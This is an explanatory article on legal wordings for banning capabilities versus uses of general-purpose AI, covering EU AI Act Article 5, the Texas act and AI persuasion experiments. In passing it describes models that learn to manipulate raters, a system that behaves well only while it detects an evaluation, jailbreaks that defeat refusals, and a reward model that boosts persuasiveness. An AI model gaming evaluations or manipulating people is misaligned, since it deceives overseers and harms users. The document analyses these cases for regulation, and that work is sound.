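# Banning capabilities versus banning uses for general-purpose AI models

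## What it means to ban a capability, a purpose or a use

Legislators who want to keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of some harmful activity can word the prohibition in several ways. A capability ban forbids a system because it is able to do the harmful thing. A use ban forbids people from using a system to do it, whatever its makers intended. Other rules fall between these two. Some restrict the purpose for which a company makes or sells a system, and others allow a capable system onto the market only if it has adequate safeguards. The choice of wording matters little for a machine with a single job, because its abilities, purpose and use are nearly the same. They differ much more for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One such model can draft letters, write software and explain blood tests, and it can also do many things that some law forbids, although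 nobody built it to do them.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input into an output. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, requiring that it be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

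An AI system is the product people use, made up of a model together with its interface, standing instructions, filters and tools, such as web search. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, treats an interface as a system component in its guidance on AI agents, so adding a chat window to a model is enough to make it a system. The difference between a model and a system matters because a filter in the system may block what the model would otherwise produce.

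A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor traffic, quickly tighten a filter or cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines without the developer's filters.

The EU AI Act splits responsibility between the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses a system in its own activity. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployer who changes a system's purpose can become a provider under the Act.

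### What it is for a model to be able to do something

People often say a model "can" do something if somebody has seen it do so, but this test is unreliable. It counts lucky successes, such as when a program that prints random digits happens to print a correct sum. It also misses abilities that nobody has seen yet, since a model that fails at a task today may manage it tomorrow when the user phrases the request better.

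Philosophers have long analysed human ability with a conditional: a person is able to swim if she would swim were she to try. Applying this to a model requires a substitute for trying, and one version of the analysis uses the best explanation of the model's output. On this version, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, its outputs reliably succeed whenever the best explanation of them is that they aim at the task. This does not require the model to have a mind, because "aims" is a claim about what the output responds to, which a tester can check by changing the input.

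For example, a model might be asked to rate people who apply to rent a flat. If it is performing that task, its rating should change when a tester adds three missed payments to an applicant's file, but not when the tester rewords the request about the same file. A model that gives everyone 70 is not rating applicants, even if they all deserve 70. A model that has memorised past applicants' ratings from its training data is not rating them either, and a tester will discover this by giving it a new applicant.

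This rules out lucky successes, but it leaves "some set of conditions" undefined, which causes problems for a legal rule about capabilities. The conditions include the phrasing of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the number of attempts and the tools the model can use. Elicitation is a tester's effort to find the combination that brings out the most a model can do. Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, it produces a different model, so any later success belongs to the new one. But if very little fine-tuning is enough, the original model probably already had the ability, and the amount needed gives a rough idea of how hard that ability was to bring out.

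Techniques applied after the initial training can greatly improve what a model can do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed such techniques, including tool use, better prompting and scaffolding, which is software that leads a model through a job in steps. To compare them, they estimated how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. The survey involved no new experiments and its techniques date from 2023, so the general size of the effect is more reliable than the exact multiples. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), relying on a review with matching figures, concluded that policy may need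 to anticipate such gains.

Davidson and colleagues add that a wide range of people, not only the original developer, can make these improvements. A provider could therefore comply with a capability ban at release and violate it a year later without changing the model.

A claim that a model can do something is incomplete unless it specifies how many attempts, which tools and how much further training the model gets. In practice, "capability" means what a model can do when somebody prompts it, gives it tools or trains it further with reasonable effort, and a statute that says only "capable of" leaves a court to decide what is reasonable. More effort also reveals more latent capabilities, which are those that nobody designed in and that ordinary use may never show.

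Researchers do not agree on a formal definition either. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two possible definitions. Under the first, a model has a capability if its outputs over a stated range of inputs are close to the right ones. Under the second, a model has a capability for addition if any circuit in it can add, even if that circuit is never active. The paper also distinguishes between capabilities that are robustly present, partly present and completely absent. The choice of definition matters to a legislator because a model might pass a test of its outputs over every input on an official list and still contain the forbidden circuit.

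### Tendencies and safeguards

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do, and both differ from what its safeguards allow. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary EU code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, treats these separately. It lists skill at cyberattacks and at manipulation as capabilities. It lists making things up and deploying capabilities in harmful ways as propensities, or tendencies. Another category, affordances and other sources of risk, includes the model's access to tools, how its provider releases it, and how easily an outsider can remove its guardrails.

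The Code also calls for different tests of capabilities and safeguards. To test what a model can do, evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse it and, where appropriate, use the version with the fewest safeguards. To test the safeguards, they try to defeat them by fine-tuning the model or using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Neither test can replace the other, because a chatbot that declines a thousand requests has shown a tendency to refuse but may still be able to do what was asked.

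Developers' protective measures divide along the same lines. Data filtering removes material on a chosen subject before training, and unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills but keeps the rest. Both target the capability itself. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In the terms of the conditional analysis, it makes attempts rarer but may not change how good they are. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt ever drew out an attempt, it would be odd to insist that the model still had the ability, but rules have to deal with refusals that work only most of the time. An output filter doesn't change the model, so even with a perfect filter the model could still produce the forbidden output, though the system could not deliver it.

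### Four wordings

Under a capability ban, a provider breaks the rule by supplying a system that can do the forbidden thing, even if no one has been harmed yet. A regulator has to prove only that the system has the capability, not what the provider intended or what its customers did. This appeals to people worried about irreversible harms. The drawbacks are that whether a system is found to have the capability can change with the elicitation budget, and that an accused provider has to argue that its product is unable to do something.

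A purpose ban also applies to the provider who makes or supplies the system, but enforcing it requires proof of intention. EU law establishes intention largely from documents. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An auditor can check these quickly, but a company can rewrite them just as easily. The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers departures from the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely, but a pure purpose ban does not cover such misuse. Inspecting the software will not settle its purpose either. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish a system's internal objectives from its purpose. For example, an office assistant may have the objective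 of answering questions accurately from a set of documents, while its purpose is to help one department with certain tasks.

Under a conditional ban, a provider may supply a capable system if adequate safeguards prevent the forbidden result. A regulator must therefore prove both that the system has the capability and that its safeguards are inadequate, and needs a standard for what counts as adequate. Safeguards that were sound at release can fail when someone publishes a new jailbreak, so the law must also say whether the provider's duty continues after the sale.

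A use ban is the oldest kind of rule and the simplest in concept. Someone, usually a deployer, breaks it when they use a model in the forbidden way. The regulator must prove that they did so but does not need to test the model. To prove this, it must find out what happened, often inside a company that does not want to disclose it, and by then someone has usually been harmed.

Statutes mix bans on capabilities, purposes and uses. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the AI Act's list of prohibitions covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so a single clause can bind both a provider and a deployer.

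### Social scoring, worded four ways

The EU forbids social scoring, which roughly means rating people on their social behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Suppose a letting agency wants to reject applicants because of their quarrels on social media. It could buy a tenant-scoring program that the vendor trained on past tenancies and advertises for this purpose. A clerk could instead use a spreadsheet and deduct ten points for each quarrel, or paste the applicants' posts into a general language model and ask for a mark out of a hundred. Using the language model this way takes no technical skill. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, a 2024 commentary for the US think tank Brookings, observes that an employer can turn a generative model into a screening tool for job applicants simply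 by instructing it to rate them.

| Wording | Tenant-scoring program | Spreadsheet | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban, broad reading | Vendor breaks the rule | Vendor breaks the rule | Developer breaks the rule |
| Capability ban, narrow reading | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Purpose ban | Vendor breaks the rule | No breach | No breach |
| Conditional ban | Breach, unless safeguards disable the advertised function | Breach, unless the vendor can put safeguards on arithmetic | Depends on how well refusals and filters hold |
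| Use ban | Agency breaks the rule | Agency breaks the rule | Agency breaks the rule |

The capability ban has two readings because it is unclear what counts as social scoring. If it means producing a score from someone's behaviour, all three tools can do it. If it also includes the bad treatment that follows, none of them can, because the agency, not the software, refuses the tenancy. A court that found both results absurd might well read "capable of" as "designed for", and would then be enforcing a purpose ban.

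A legislator can exempt spreadsheets from a capability ban by defining AI systems to exclude them. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude software that runs only on rules written by people, and the National Law Review, a legal news site, lists spreadsheets among the excluded products in its summary of the guidelines. But if the use ban covers only AI systems, the agency may escape that ban too, and an applicant who loses a flat because of a spreadsheet formula is no better off than one who loses it because of a neural network. The exclusion also leaves language models under the capability ban. Counting only what a tool adds to its user's own abilities might seem more promising. The spreadsheet contributed little beyond sums, because the clerk chose the criteria and the penalties. A language model would remain under the ban because it can choose the criteria by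 itself.

The purpose ban reasonably does not apply to the language model's developer. If a software firm builds the same model into a product that rates tenants by their quarrels, the ban applies to that firm, because it becomes the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose. Under the conditional ban, what a developer can do to prevent tenant ratings depends largely on who runs the model. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter for them, but the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on whatever safeguards remain in the weights after other people fine-tune them.

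### Why rules for predictive tools fit generative models badly

Many of the regulators' methods, such as audits and impact assessments, date from when AI was mostly used for prediction. Wang, Barocas and colleagues describe how a developer of a predictive system starts with a task, such as forecasting whether a borrower will repay, collects past cases with known outcomes and trains a model to reproduce those outcomes. The developer holds back some cases to test the model. An evaluator therefore knows what to test and on what range of inputs, and a second evaluator with the same data should get the same result. The developer and customer often build the system together, so both can foresee whom it might hurt.

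Generative models start without such a task. A developer trains a language model to fill in missing words in vast amounts of text, and the model acquires the ability to rate a tenant or debug a program as a by-product. Without a single task, evaluators have no one set of correct answers to hold back for testing. They test broad abilities such as reasoning instead, whose connection with performance in any particular job Wang, Barocas and colleagues call tenuous. Regulators who want a firmer measure use the model's size or the computing power that went into it. Both are easy to measure but are poor indicators of harm. A computing threshold can cover a climate model and miss a misinformation bot built with less computing power.

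They make the same objection to SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable of" causing or enabling critical harm. They argue that the answer depends on users and organisations the developer cannot observe. This argument is persuasive for tenant scoring, where the harm comes almost entirely from what the agency does with the score, but weaker for dangerous technical knowledge, where an accurate answer is useful to whoever obtains it.

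*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the number of functions, and compares AI with knives. A standard-setter can specify a scalpel's handle and who may hold it because a scalpel has one job, but nobody could list all the uses of a Swiss army knife in advance. General-purpose models are even more versatile, since a new prompt is enough to produce a new use. The risks vary with the uses, as a kitchen knife can dice a tomato, open a parcel or wound someone. Society has responded with many partial rules, including restrictions on switchblades, a ban on knives in aircraft cabins, licences for surgeons and criminal penalties for stabbing. In their account, no government bans objects for being able to cut. For AI, Coglianese and Crum favour rules that make developers and users manage their own risks, and they doubt that fixed technical requirements,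 performance standards or liability after the fact will be enough on their own.

This argument is strongest against any scheme that requires a provider to test every use before release. It is weaker against a ban on one named act, because a legislator can ban social scoring without knowing what else the model might do. The knife comparison is also imperfect, because a user can change what a model does by asking but cannot turn a pocketknife into a switchblade that way.

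Wang, Barocas and colleagues think regulators should generally target applications and consequences, with some exceptions. They think rules on a technology's own properties make sense when rules on its use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rules outweigh their harms. Tenant scoring does not meet the first condition, because a regulator can find and fine the letting agency. Help with biological weapons is a far better candidate, because a penalty after an attack comes too late and the aim is to make the act impossible as well as illegal.

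## The EU's bans on manipulation and social scoring

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the AI practices that the EU forbids. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, and Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring. None of these bans covers a system merely because it can manipulate or score people. However, the words "effect" and "reasonably likely" make a system's capabilities partly relevant, so the European Commission expects developers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards.

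### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's April 2021 proposal made intent a condition of both manipulation bans, which applied only if a system used its technique "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. In briefings, the Commission gave the example of an AI system that finds which inaudible sound best keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, predicted that these bans would have little practical impact. A vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to reconfigure it for manipulation, and few vendors would admit to intending that. Sellers of stalkerware, software for secretly tracking another person, already disguised it as a way for parents to track their children. The draft ban on social scoring had a similar weakness. Vendors would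 blame their customers for any bad treatment, the customers would reply that the score had not determined the decision, and nobody would clearly be liable.

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to distorted behaviour | "In order to" distort it | Objective or effect of distorting it |
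| Vulnerabilities, point (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, including financial harm |
| Who may not use social scoring | Public authorities and those acting for them | Anyone, public or private |

Adding "effect" removes the need to prove intent, and including financial harm extends the ban to many sales tactics that the draft would have missed. But the harm must now be significant. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had also objected that harm can build up without a single serious event. Recital 29 of the final Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) expressly includes harms "accumulated over time".

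### What counts as manipulation

Point (a) applies only if four conditions are all met. Somebody must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. That technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A plausible causal chain must also connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

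Subliminal techniques work below or beyond conscious awareness, as when a video flashes an image too briefly for viewers to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, and can count even if the person notices the attempt but can't resist it. In paragraph 69 of its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets "purposefully" to include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A model may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or from training in which manipulating human raters led to higher scores. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider avoids the ban by taking appropriate preventive measures.

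Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information in ways that undermine a person's choices, such as a chatbot imitating a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission also mentions a system that detects an evaluation and behaves well only until it ends, which may fall under the ban if significant harm is reasonably likely. Ordinary factual errors by a generative model may not count as deception if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health care.

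The provider, the deployer or the system itself can have the objective of distorting behaviour. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's intended purpose, because instructions and sales material seldom state a manipulative aim. A company therefore cannot avoid point (a) by rewriting those documents, although it could avoid a ban based only on intended purpose that way. If a technique has the effect of distorting behaviour, the authority does not have to find an aim, because "intent is not a necessary requirement" (paragraph 76).

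For point (a), the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission's test, taken from EU consumer law, is the likely effect on an average member of the targeted group. If a system tailors its messages so closely to individuals that the group has no average member, the authority may examine the effect on particular individuals instead. Open persuasion remains lawful, as does a language course that uses subliminal techniques, provided the learners know about them and freely agree.

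Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on who suffers it. The Commission's guidelines exempt a therapeutic chatbot that subliminally steers people away from smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The harm condition therefore narrows the ban considerably, since the same technique could be unlawful in a chatbot that sold bad investments.

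Point (b) replaces the list of techniques with a requirement that the system exploit a vulnerability. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the ban presumes that the protected groups are less able to make one. The Commission excludes loneliness from point (b) because anyone may experience it, but exploiting a lonely person could still fall under point (a).

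### What counts as social scoring

Point (c) covers bad treatment that occurs in an unrelated context, is unjustified, or is out of proportion to what people did. The score must come from evaluating or classifying people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics.

The European Commission interprets the phrase "over a certain period of time" as excluding a one-off rating based on a very specific context, but warns authorities not to let companies exploit that limit. A letting agency that pastes three years of an applicant's posts into a language model would probably meet the condition. It is less clear whether an agency that rates an applicant on one quarrel from last week would meet it.

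The guidelines' example of unrelated contexts is a tax authority that picks people for inspection partly by their social habits and internet connections. Their example of disproportionate treatment is a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents who have low trust scores for behaviour such as returning library books late. Credit scores based on income and expenses are generally lawful if lenders comply with consumer law. Passengers' ratings of a driver are also normally outside the ban, because the platform only adds up human opinions.

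The Commission also partly answers the worry that vendors and customers would blame each other. A score must play "a sufficiently important role" in the bad treatment but need not be its only cause, and the ban can apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. For the second point, the Commission relies on a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. An agency can still argue that its staff barely looked at the score. In paragraph 171, however, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer, each within its own responsibilities, to demonstrate during an inspection that the practice is legitimate. An auditor can ask for the data sources and decision records instead of reconstructing them.

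### How capability comes back

Points (a), (b) and (c) do not use the word "capable", but the European Commission uses it repeatedly in its guidelines to explain them. Paragraph 83 extends the manipulation ban to techniques whose effect "is capable of materially distorting" behaviour, even if nobody intends it. Under paragraph 84, the effects do not need to have happened yet. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise, such as strenuous sport without rest or water, although its provider meant it to improve their health. If the provider has not taken appropriate measures against the harm, the "mere fact that the chatbot is capable of appreciably impairing individual autonomy" and distorting behaviour harmfully is enough for a breach. The law firm Freshfields also reads the guidelines as covering effects that are only likely or capable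 of materialising.

This is still much narrower than a capability ban. The ban applies only if a system deploys a technique, so the authority assesses what that technique could do to people, not what else the model could produce under a different prompt. A model that gives sensible advice as an exercise coach does not break the rule just because it could also write a manipulative sales script. The provider's safeguards also affect the outcome. In practice, the Commission's reading turns much of the manipulation ban into a conditional ban.

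The guidelines treat social scoring similarly. A score must lead to bad treatment "or be capable of leading" to it, a condition that alone would cover almost any rating. But someone must also intend the system for evaluating people or use it that way, so a general language model does not fall under the ban just because it can score a tenant out of a hundred.

A court may reject the Commission's use of "capable", because the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice has final authority over the Act's meaning. In points (a) and (b), "reasonably likely" describes the harm and not the distortion of behaviour, so a defendant could argue that the distortion must actually have occurred. Paragraph 57 of the guidelines supports this argument by calling for a narrow interpretation of bans that carry the highest fines. The Commission would reply that the Act also bans placing these systems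 on the market, and that this part of the ban would have little effect if an authority had to wait until a system had distorted someone's behaviour. This reply is persuasive when a provider can test a system's likely effects before release, but less so when the only evidence is a model's general skill at persuasion.

### What the Commission expects for general-purpose systems

The bans apply to general-purpose systems as well as those with a stated purpose. In paragraph 40 the European Commission tells providers not to supply systems "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used in a manner prohibited" by Article 5. It expects them to take "effective and verifiable measures" against reasonably foreseeable prohibited behaviour and misuse, where those measures are feasible and proportionate. Before releasing a chatbot that might manipulate people, the provider should put in place measures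 such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and controls for users. Providers should also rule out prohibited practices in their contracts and explain in their instructions how deployers must oversee the system.

Deployers must not use any system for a prohibited practice or bypass its guardrails. Paragraph 14 discusses an employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions, which another part of Article 5 forbids except for medical or safety reasons. The employer breaks the ban whether or not the provider's terms exclude that use, though an exclusion is useful evidence for the provider.

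The Commission accepts that a provider sometimes cannot know the context in which a customer will use a function. In those cases, paragraph 41 of its guidelines lets the provider rely mainly on instructions and restrictions in the terms of use. The guidelines cite points (d) to (h) as examples of bans tied to a specific purpose, including predicting crime and recognising emotions at work, but do not cite manipulation or social scoring. Expecting more from the provider makes sense for manipulation, because the provider can test whether the chatbot's own replies are manipulative. This is harder to defend for scoring, because a provider that sees a request for a rating often cannot tell whether the result will be used to deny someone a flat. The Commission introduces its examples with "in particular", which leaves room to treat scoring like the bans it cites.

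The Commission expects a provider to act if it learns that a customer is misusing its system. A developer of a hosted model may learn this from its own checks, though the guidelines rule out general monitoring of customers. Developers of open-weight models are much less likely to notice misuse, but they remain subject to Article 5 even if they publish a system under a free and open-source licence.

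For an auditor, "verifiable" is the most useful word in paragraph 40 of the guidelines. The auditor can read the contract and try to break the safeguards, but the guidelines don't set a failure rate above which safeguards are inadequate. Persuasion experiments can measure a model's influence, but someone must still decide how much influence is too much.

### A chatbot that sells insurance to elderly people

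Suppose an insurer licenses a general chatbot to sell funeral cover. It instructs the chatbot to keep customers over 75 talking, tell them the offer is about to expire and remind them of the cost their children will face whenever they hesitate. The insurer uses the system, so it is a deployer. Its written instruction shows that the chatbot's objective is to influence older people, and why. The European Commission gives the example of a system that targets older people with insurance offers "by exploiting their reduced cognitive capacity", and places it under point (b).

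The authority needs to prove more than the instruction. Many people over 75 handle sales calls well, so it should show that the script exploits a weakness connected with age. It must also show that the script causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A cheap policy that customers can cancel within a week might not cause enough harm, whereas unnecessary policies that consume someone's savings match the harm the Commission describes. If the insurer used the same script on customers of every age, point (a) would probably fit better.

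The chatbot's provider could also be liable, because high-pressure selling to elderly people is easy to foresee. The authority would examine whether the provider had prohibited it in the contract, trained the model to refuse such instructions and tested whether it did. If the insurer had to work around those refusals, the provider would have a much stronger defence and the insurer a weaker one.

In a second version of the case, the insurer gives no such instruction. It asks the same chatbot only to sell funeral cover, and fine-tunes it on past conversations that ended in a sale. The chatbot learns the same pressure tactics, and older customers give in to them most often. No document shows an aim to exploit anyone, so the authority has to rely on the chatbot's effect.

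To establish the effect, the authority needs a comparison. The insurer might randomly assign its older customers to the chatbot or to a plain web form. If 9% of the chatbot group and 2% of the web-form group bought cover they already had, the random assignment would make other explanations unlikely. The authority could then check the conversation records to see which tactics the chatbot had used. Without an experiment, the insurer could argue that customers who choose to talk to a chatbot are already more interested in buying insurance.

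Point (b) is also harder to apply because the system must exploit a vulnerability, not merely affect older people more. In paragraph 110, the Commission says that a system with an unintended bias against poorer people does not automatically exploit them, but that this changes if the company knows about the discrimination and the likely significant harm and does not correct it. If a court applied the same reasoning to age, the insurer might not be liable in the first month but might become liable after ignoring a series of complaints. Point (a) does not require exploiting a vulnerability, but under it the insurer could claim that the manipulation was incidental and that the provider had taken suitable precautions.

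The insurer would not be in breach if its chatbot had neither the instruction nor the effect, even if the chatbot could apply the same pressure when told to. A capability ban would treat all three chatbots alike.

### Texas and the proof of intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires intent, whereas effect is enough under the EU's ban. Its manipulation section forbids developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to another person or criminal activity. The funeral insurer would probably not breach this section, even with its written instruction, because buying unnecessary insurance is none of those things.

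Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a distressed user to injure himself. If its deployer instructed it to do so, the deployer breaks both laws. If the chatbot learned the behavior in training and nobody intended it, Texas has no manipulation case, but in the EU the deployer or provider may be liable under point (a) if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and adequate measures were missing.

Texas's ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies, as the EU's did in the 2021 draft. It also requires intent, but only the intent to calculate a score, and the score need only be one that "results or may result" in bad treatment. An agency that runs a scoring program intends to calculate scores, so its intent should be easy to prove. Other sections of the law are much harder to breach. One forbids developing or deploying a system with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights,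 and a developer of a general-purpose model could nearly always point to another aim. Under the section on discrimination, a worse outcome for a protected group is not enough by itself to show intent.

A common objection to such laws is that intent is too hard to prove. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are persuasive on this point about vendors, who have every reason to describe a manipulative product as something else. Developers of general-purpose models, however, often have no intent to manipulate anyone, however much harm their customers do. Texas accepts this result and exempts a defendant from liability if another person used its system in a prohibited way.

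The objection is much weaker against deployers. Someone who configures a chatbot usually writes down in ordinary language what it should do, and the funeral insurer's instruction would be better evidence of intent than most investigators obtain. Training examples, internal messages and sales targets for staff can support it. There is no such evidence when a company trains a chatbot to maximise sales and the chatbot learns pressure tactics without being instructed to use them. Under an intent rule, the company then benefits from not checking closely what the chatbot does, unless a court infers intent from its decision to keep the system running once it knew the consequences.

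Texas's procedure makes that evidence harder to obtain. Only the state attorney general can sue violators under the act, and the office can demand information after receiving a complaint. The act lists eight items it can request, four of which are "high-level" descriptions of matters such as the system's purpose, inputs and outputs. A chatbot's actual instructions would have to come under the last item, which covers other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. The company then gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

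A rule based on effects is not always easier to enforce. An authority could read the insurer's instruction in a few minutes, but proving what its chatbot did to older customers might take months and an experiment. The advantage of the EU's approach is that an authority can use whichever kind of evidence it has.

### The enforcement record

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August of that year. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced enforcement action under Article 5. The forum, a data protection think tank, also described enforcement as highly scattered,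 with several authorities in the same country responsible for different prohibitions.

Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has since completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries. It announced this in September in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered incidents at AI laboratories.

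The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. National authorities remain responsible for Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 has also banned certain systems that generate intimate images (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under points (a), (b) or (c), and no court has tested the Commission's use of "capable" in a published case under them.

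## Measuring manipulation: persuasion experiments and company thresholds

The EU's ban on manipulation applies to techniques that a system deploys. To ban the ability to manipulate, a legislator would need a test that distinguishes manipulative models from merely persuasive ones. Researchers can measure fairly well how much a chatbot changes people's opinions. Showing that manipulation is a separate skill is much harder, because the most persuasive chatbots work mainly by supplying many relevant claims quickly, which people also want from a good tutor or adviser.

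### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

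The researchers varied the size of the models, the instructions in the prompt, the information the model had about the listener, and the post-training, which is any training after a model's initial training on text. One method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect.

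| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model added to open-weight Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, compared with an older version | 3.50 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

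In relative terms, post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%. Using personal information about the listener, the method many people fear most, had little effect. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

Most of the changes that made the model more persuasive also led it to make more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

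### Cheap improvements and a capability threshold

Suppose a law banned any chatbot that moved opinion by more than eight points in a test like this one. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, would pass with about six points. With the reward model it reached about nine, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model is a separate program, so an outsider could use one to push a compliant model past the limit without changing its weights.

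Regulators could respond by counting everything a model can be made to do with reasonable effort, but then the original provider and the providers of most other competent chat models would be in breach. Counting only what the model does as released would make the ban easy to evade. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would do no better, because a tenfold increase in computing power added less persuasiveness than the reward model added to the Llama models.

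The improvement took little computing power but considerable work. Hackenburg and colleagues built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with paid participants, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI could refuse to serve a customer who tried this for a propaganda campaign, but publishing an open-weight reward model of similar quality would remove that obstacle. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence requires no additional training.

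### Models against skilled people

A legislator might prefer a threshold based on human ability, such as being more persuasive than an expert. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that current models already meet that threshold in written conversation. The models' toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the 275 people whose results the researchers estimated individually, none reliably did better than the AI. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not significantly improve their results.

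The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The same model can therefore fall above or below an expert-level threshold depending on whether its replies are shortened and delayed. The developer of a hosted model could impose both limits, but customers would lose the long, fast answers they need for other work.

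These effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give a political chatbot that much attention unpaid.

### Trying to separate manipulation from persuasion

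None of these results distinguishes manipulating people from informing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), makes that distinction central. It defines rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons while being open about the goal. It defines manipulation as bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. In the study's terms, manipulation always causes process harm, even when it fails to persuade, because it disrespects the person's ability to decide. It causes outcome harm only if it changes a belief or action to the person's disadvantage.

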